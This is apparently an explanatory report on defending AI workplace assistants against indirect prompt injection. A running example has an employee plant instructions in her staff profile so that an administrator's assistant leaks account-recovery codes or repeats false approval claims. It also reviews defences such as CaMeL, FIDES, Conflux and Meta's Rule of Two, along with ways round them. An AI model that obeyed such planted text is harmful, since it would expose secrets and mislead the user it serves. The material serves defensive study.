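| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 readings, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000.

Real readings are not independent, so the true figure can be much lower or higher than 63%. For example, if one planted text in 100 always works on a certain model and the others never do, a randomly chosen text has a 1% chance of working at least once, whether the model reads it once or 100 times, because every reading gives the same result.

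The opposite can happen if the text is read under different conditions each time. If one of 100 administrators uses an assistant that will obey the text, a randomly chosen administrator has a 1% chance of being that one, but the attack is certain to have worked once all 100 have read the profile. So if all we know is that each of 100 readings has a 1% chance, the overall chance could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Whoever planted the text can also raise the chance per reading by rewriting it whenever nothing happens.

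Tests with repeated attempts suggest that a model's resistance varies by scenario. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Evidently, attacks kept failing in some scenarios however often they were repeated, and succeeded quickly in others. For a company, the average rate therefore matters less than whether its own assistant is one of the weak cases, which a published benchmark can't show.

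### What a low rate is worth

A model that ignores nearly all planted instructions removes most of the danger from casual attempts, such as the joke instructions in LinkedIn biographies. It also makes a serious attack slower and riskier for the attacker. A colleague who needs 50 tries instead of one has to keep editing a record that carries their name, and someone could notice any of those versions. Companies already accept security measures that sometimes fail, such as relying on staff to spot phishing emails. If the worst outcome is an odd sentence in a summary, a failure rate of 1% may be acceptable.

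Security engineers set a stricter standard for a boundary, meaning a control that other parts of a system rely on. Nasr and colleagues describe a convention that a defence is robust only if the strongest attackers, who know how it works and have plenty of computing power, can't reliably get past it. A file store that let one unauthorised person in 100 open the recovery codes would count as broken, because the people who want the codes would keep trying. No benchmark can show that a model meets this standard, because even a perfect score means only that none of the attacks tested worked.

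In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Training has since made models much better at resisting them, but there is still no guarantee that a model will do so, since even the best model in *FrontierBreach* failed in some runs.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Cherny was comparing Opus 5 with earlier models, and Schneier was asking whether any system is secure. A company has to ask how much harm one successful attack would do. Mallory needs to get the recovery codes only once, so it doesn't help that Ruth's assistant ignored the instructions in Mallory's profile the first 99 times it read them. For data like that, the company needs defences that still work when the model follows a planted instruction.

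## Defences that limit what planted content can cause

Several designs assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model. They use software outside the model to control which actions run and where data can go, so Mallory's text achieves little even if the model obeys it.

### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

These designs mostly try to enforce two rules from the 1970s, which *SPA* (2026) states for AI agents. Under Bell–LaPadula, sensitive data should not flow to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. Under Biba, less trustworthy data should not influence actions that need more trustworthy input.

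Mallory's attack breaks both. If Readers(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, Bell–LaPadula allows a copy from a source *s* to a destination *d* only when

Readers(*d*) ⊆ Readers(*s*)

Only administrators may read the recovery file, but both they and Mallory may read her onboarding page, so copying the file to the page is forbidden. The attack violates the Biba integrity model one step earlier, when an administrator's assistant uses a new employee's introduction to decide which protected files to open. The introduction is reliable enough for a summary of new staff, but not for that decision.

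Enforcing either rule would therefore have kept the codes from Mallory, but in other cases only one rule would help. If she planted an instruction to delete the file, only Biba would help, because no data would reach her. If the assistant put the codes on her page by mistake, without being instructed to, only Bell–LaPadula would help.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turn both rules into labels that software can check. Their system, FIDES, labels each piece of data with its authorised readers and with a mark for trusted or untrusted. When the model reads several pieces, the software keeps only the readers they have in common, and one untrusted piece makes the whole context untrusted. With suitable policies, Ruth's session would go like this:

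| Step | Who may read the context | Trusted? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks for a summary | Everyone | Yes | – |
| The model reads nine profiles | All staff | No | Allow |
| The model asks for the recovery file | All staff | No | Block, if protected files need a trusted context |
| Without that policy, the file enters the context | Administrators | No | – |
| The model asks to copy it to Mallory's page | Administrators | No | Block, because Mallory isn't a permitted reader |
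| The assistant answers Ruth | Administrators | No | Allow |

*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, applies the same test to outgoing data and lets it leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Labels also restrict legitimate work. Once the recovery codes are in the context, the assistant can't write even a start date on Mallory's page, because the software can't trace the model's words to their sources.

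Somebody also has to assign the labels, and *RTBAS* (2025) calls this an open problem and a likely burden on developers. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as "trusted" by default if someone forgets to label it. Labelling the whole staff directory as company data would have a similar effect, because the software would then treat Mallory's paragraph as her employer's.

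### Cutting the session to shared rights

Instead of sorting authors into trusted and untrusted, software can use the permissions they already have. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, allow an action only if everyone who influenced it would be allowed to take it. After the assistant has read text by authors *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, Ruth's session keeps only these rights:

Acc(Ruth) ∩ Acc(*a*₁) ∩ … ∩ Acc(*a*ₙ)

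Text from another author can remove rights from this set but never add any. The wording of Mallory's text makes no difference, because the software doesn't have to recognise an injection. Because her profile is in the context and she may not open the recovery file, the session may not open it either. Ruth still gets her summary, because all staff may read profiles.

Mallory can't edit her onboarding page, so the software would refuse to copy the file there as well as refuse to open it. If she had named a page of team notes that all staff may edit, the software would allow the write, and only its refusal to open the file would stop the theft. Conflux treats reading as a separate check, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say their theorem doesn't cover exfiltration. A company that wants protection against such theft has to limit the right to read as well as the right to act.

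Rights disappear quickly. Say Ruth has 200 rights, 40 of which all staff share, and any other author has a 10% chance of holding each of the remaining 160. These figures are invented. If the chances are independent, the expected number of rights left after *n* authors is

40 + 160 × 0.1ⁿ

That is 56 after one author, about 42 after two and about 40 after three. In a real company, rights are bundled by job, so a single sales assistant's profile would probably remove nearly all of Ruth's administrative rights. An AI assistant that had read help-desk tickets in the morning couldn't reset a password that afternoon.

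Part of the loss is avoidable. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest having the assistant take sensitive actions before it reads untrusted text, or read that text in a separate branch. If Ruth asks the assistant to unlock Daniel's account and summarise the new joiners, it can unlock the account first. Reordering doesn't help when the action needs the untrusted text, as when Ruth wants accounts created under the names people give in their profiles.

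The scheme also depends on a complete record of authorship. If a trusted colleague copies Mallory's paragraph into a new document and the system lists only the colleague as author, the calculation leaves Mallory out. The record can also be lost within a session, because software may replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary written by the model. According to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), a program that checks actions against the user's request may then treat the summary as the user's own words, including anything planted text contributed to it. The paper's remedy is to give the checking program only what the user typed, unchanged.

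Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents this kind of privilege escalation if the record of influence is accurate and the software enforces the rule correctly. Their runs on the AgentDojo benchmark involved only reading data, so they report no attack success rate for the actions the rule is meant to block.

### A reader with no tools

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the pattern as pairing a privileged model, which has the tools but never sees untrusted text, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools.

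For Ruth's request, the privileged model requests the recent joiners, and the software passes each "about me" paragraph to the quarantined model. That model can return only fields the developer has defined, such as a previous industry chosen from a list of 20. Even if it follows Mallory's instructions completely, it cannot open a file. For Mallory's entry, it can return "retail" or, at worst, a wrong industry.

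This design is stronger when the fields are narrower. A choice among 20 options carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is far too little for an instruction. A 300-character field called "interests" could hold Mallory's whole request, and if the privileged model then read that field, her request would reach it just as it would have without the defence.

Narrow fields leave out information. If Aisha writes that she is a trained first-aider and the developer didn't provide a field for that, it won't appear in the summary. The software can compensate by showing Ruth the original paragraph without passing it to the privileged model.

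FIDES combines such a reader with its labels. It keeps untrusted results in variables hidden from the main model, so the context stays trusted for longer. Costa and colleagues found that, with policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself.

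### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, builds on Willison's pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. On Ruth's request it would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model sees Ruth's request and a description of the tools, but no profiles. It writes a short program that fetches the recent joiners' profiles, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows Ruth the result.
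2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the profiles in variables that the privileged model never reads.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the company's policy allows it to go to that destination.

The program contains no step that opens account-recovery.docx, and nothing in a profile can add one. Mallory's request can end up in the text of the summary, but the software won't carry it out.

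The check in step 4 matters when the plan already includes a risky action. Suppose Ruth asks for a summary with starting salaries to be sent to each joiner's manager, and the program takes the managers' names from the profiles. Mallory could enter her own name as the manager's. The plan wouldn't change, but the salaries would go to her unless a policy requires that the recipient be allowed to read them. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that CaMeL does no such checking if the operator hasn't written any policies.

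Narisetty and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended system, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the task performance comparable, but later tests with other models found a much larger drop, as the table below shows. A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, but works poorly for a request like "sort out whatever these tickets ask for", because the steps depend on text the planner isn't allowed to see.

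The CaMeL paper also describes ways around its own defence. In one, an attacker causes an error in the running program and learns something about the hidden data from whether the program stops.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap when several agents work together. They gave three agents separate CaMeL protection: one queried a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and a coordinator passed work between them. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first agent and the coordinator correctly handled it as data. But the coordinator included its summary of the data in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. ServiceNow's agents had a similar weakness, since text in a ticket could cause a second agent to act.

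The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across the benchmark used to test it, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small gap between the last two figures is an average over a fixed set of attacks and may understate the benefit of multi-CaMeL. The job-applicant test shows that an attack aimed at the boundary between agents can work. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

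### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives companies a rule they can apply without a new architecture. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it, for example by approving actions.

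The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it is better suited to attacks by colleagues because it covers actions that "change state". For example, editing Mallory's onboarding page changes state even though no data leaves the company.

Ruth's assistant has all three properties: it reads text that other people wrote, it can open the recovery file, and it can edit pages. Her employer can't remove the first, because the assistant has to read what new staff wrote to summarise them. If the employer stops the assistant from editing pages, it may still open the recovery file, but only Ruth will see the codes. If the employer removes access to the recovery file instead, the assistant has no codes to copy. Ruth gets her summary either way, but she needs a separate session to edit pages in the first case or recover accounts in the second.

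The diagram of the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) marks each pair of properties "Safe", which overstates the protection. An agent that reads Mallory's text and can change state, but has no private data, could still delete a page or post a message in Ruth's name. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the highest-impact consequences. The limit also applies per session, and text can remain after a session ends. If the restricted assistant saves its summary as a note and an assistant with full access reads it the next week, the company has to treat the note as untrustworthy input.

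### Asking a person first

When a task requires untrusted text to influence an action, the usual defence is to ask the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The sender legitimately decides what goes in the calendar. No rule based on authorship can allow this and also stop a malicious sender from doing the same, so CaMeL and RTBAS ask for the user's approval.

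An approval request would help Ruth most if the software wrote it from the actual tool call, because the model's own description could be part of the deception. Ruth could judge the action much better from "Copy text from account-recovery.docx to a page Mallory can read, after reading Mallory's profile?" than from "Update onboarding notes?" The approval should also cover only that exact action. Conflux does this for its own permission decisions by recording the action and its details, then checking them again just before the software acts.

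The rule about which actions need approval can have holes, as Copilot Cowork's exemption for messages to its own user showed.

The greater difficulty is the number of requests. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. To use made-up numbers, if Ruth sees 50 requests a day and properly reads one in five, a malicious one has an 80% chance of getting past her. If she sees one a week, she will probably read it. A company that adds more prompts to be on the safe side may therefore get less protection from each.

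Labels can reduce the number of approval requests. The software could allow routine actions and ask for approval only when the assistant has read text by someone who lacks rights to a protected resource and then tries to use that resource. In Ruth's case, that would produce no requests for the summary and one for the recovery file. An administrator who handles tickets all day would still get many requests, because nearly every ticket comes from someone with fewer rights.

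### Smaller teams and fewer destinations

Ruth's employer could get some protection without new software by following AppOmni's advice to ServiceNow's customers and putting agents with different duties on separate teams. The agent that summarises profiles would then have only a directory search and couldn't call the agent that opens files. However, Ruth would have to know which assistant does what, and she would have to split a request that spans both, such as "summarise the new joiners and reset the passwords of any who are locked out", into two.

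Restricting where an assistant can send data works only if the restrictions also cover internal destinations. For a staff summary, the assistant could be allowed to send data only to Ruth's own conversation, which rules out both Mallory's page and outside websites. A general-purpose assistant needs more destinations, so its permissions could instead narrow as it reads. After opening an administrators-only file, it could send data only to places that only administrators can read.

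Switching off automatic image loading blocks the path that EchoLeak used but does nothing to prevent write-back. Users lose little beyond some pictures.

### Attack success and completed tasks in 2026

A defence can reduce attack success to zero by stopping the assistant from doing anything, so its attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the share of tasks the assistant still completes.

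*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks what caused the model to propose a tool call. Whenever the model proposes one, the program rewrites the retrieved text to weaken its commands and runs the model again with the earlier actions unchanged. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report ...". If the second run produces an equivalent call, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the program blocks it and prompts the agent to continue with the user's task. Mallory's request would become a statement that her profile contains a request. The second run would probably not produce a call involving the recovery file, so the program would block the original call and Ruth would still get her summary.

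AttriGuard uses language models to rewrite the text and to judge close cases, so it can't offer the kind of guarantee a fixed plan does. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took about 32 seconds per task, compared with 11 seconds with no defence and 165 with CaMeL.

In *Defense Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 65 combinations and single defences from a pool of 13, plus an undefended agent. One of the best pairs put markers around untrusted text and restricted the available tools. With a stack of four defences that also marked untrusted text, cleaned it twice and checked each action, the assistant completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks.

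Thirty of the stack's 38 failures happened because its four defences interfered with one another. A repair that preserved the source of each cleaned passage raised the share of tasks completed from 5% to 35%. In a separate test of two of the four defences, the marking step added characters to a file's identifier, so the agent requested a file that didn't exist.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that checks an agent's operations in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files and network connections. Argus works out from the user's typed request which files and sites the task involves. It pauses risky operations outside that list, and a small language model judges the unclear ones. If Argus rejects an operation, it ends only the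 process responsible, and the agent can try another way. Once a process has read a sensitive file, it may send data only to destinations named in the user's request, unless the judging model approves another.

If Ruth's assistant ran on her own Linux computer and her employer had listed the recovery file as sensitive, Argus would let the assistant open the file but would probably stop it from uploading the codes to a stranger's website. The assistant could still copy the codes into a shared working folder, because Argus lets writes there go ahead immediately. If Mallory could read that folder, she would get the codes. Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorised operations.

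Narisetty and colleagues tested a fourth approach, Progent, which checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task.

The table gives percentages without and with each defence. Rows with the same starting figures come from the same study. The figures for tasks completed come from runs without an attack, except for Progent's, which come from runs under attack.

| Defence | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
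|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 0.0 | 57.6 → 67.4 |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 0.0 | 57.6 → 38.0 |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 → 0.0 | 59.8 → 54.4 |
| Markers and tool restriction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.3 → 0.4 | 80.0 → 77.5 |
| Four-defence stack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.3 → 0.0 | 80.0 → 5.0 |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.3 → 0.0 | 80.0 → 30.0 |
| Argus | GPT-5.1 | 97.3 → 38.9 | 98.4 → 98.2 |
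| CaMeL | GPT-5.1 | 97.3 → 45.2 | 98.4 → 77.0 |
| Argus | GLM-5.2 | 56.8 → 36.9 | 98.4 → 97.6 |
| Argus | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1 → 0.0 | 96.8 → 96.8 |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 → 4.2 | 45.2 → 27.1 |

Comparisons between studies are unreliable. The same undefended model completed 57.6% of AgentDojo tasks in one study and 80.0% in another, which used a smaller selection of tasks. Argus was tested on a separate benchmark, ORBIT, in which agents run real shell commands and a case counts as a successful attack if any of five runs fails. The GPT-5.1 figures for Argus seem to cover 111 cases without the defence and 126 with it, so the improvement is approximate.

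Within each study, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the main alternative. But it stopped every attack in the two AgentDojo studies, so a company that can accept the lower completion rate still has a reason to choose it. On ORBIT, however, its failure rate was 45.2%. Some of those failures come from 15 cases that put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but those cases can account for only about 12 of the 45 percentage points.

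These figures come mainly from fixed attacks, which made earlier defences look better than they were. When He and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. The same method beat another defence, MELON, in 82% of cases. Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for particular combinations of defences, and 8% succeeded against each of the pair and the four-defence stack. The stack was no safer than the pair against these attacks, although agents using it had completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

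Narisetty and colleagues tried to trick the model that writes Progent's rules, but their attacks succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. They warn that their attack may have been weak, because the disguise meant to get the request past the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it.

### When the summary itself misleads

None of these designs does much about planted text that only changes what the assistant tells Ruth. Suppose Mallory drops the request for the recovery file. She instead writes in her profile that she has passed her identity check and that the head of IT has approved administrator access for her, and adds an instruction to put this first in summaries. Ruth's assistant repeats these claims, and Ruth grants the access herself.

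The labels allow the attack, because Ruth may read everything in the summary. The session needs no right that Mallory lacks, and CaMeL still runs exactly the program it planned. An assistant that can only read satisfies the Rule of Two, and there is no tool call for anyone to approve. Narisetty and colleagues say that action checks do not stop such attacks and that CaMeL's developers explicitly left them out. When testing AttriGuard, He and colleagues also excluded them.

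The same method can also hide information. Mallory could ask for summaries to leave out that her references haven't arrived, and Ruth would have no reason to notice that anything was missing.

People could always lie in a staff profile, but a summary makes the lie more effective because it can turn "Mallory writes that she has approval" into "Mallory has approval", stated as neutrally as her start date. If Ruth read the profile itself, she would at least know that the claim came from Mallory.

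The software can prevent some of this by taking facts such as identity checks from the personnel system, never from free text, and by showing the author's name beside every claim that comes from a profile. It also helps to have the profiles read by a model that has no tools and can only fill in narrow fields, because it can't pass on an invented approval unless a developer has created a field for one. For anything else, Ruth has to check the claim with the head of IT before she acts on it. She can do that for a request for administrator access, but checking every line about every new joiner would save her little or no time over reading the profiles herself.
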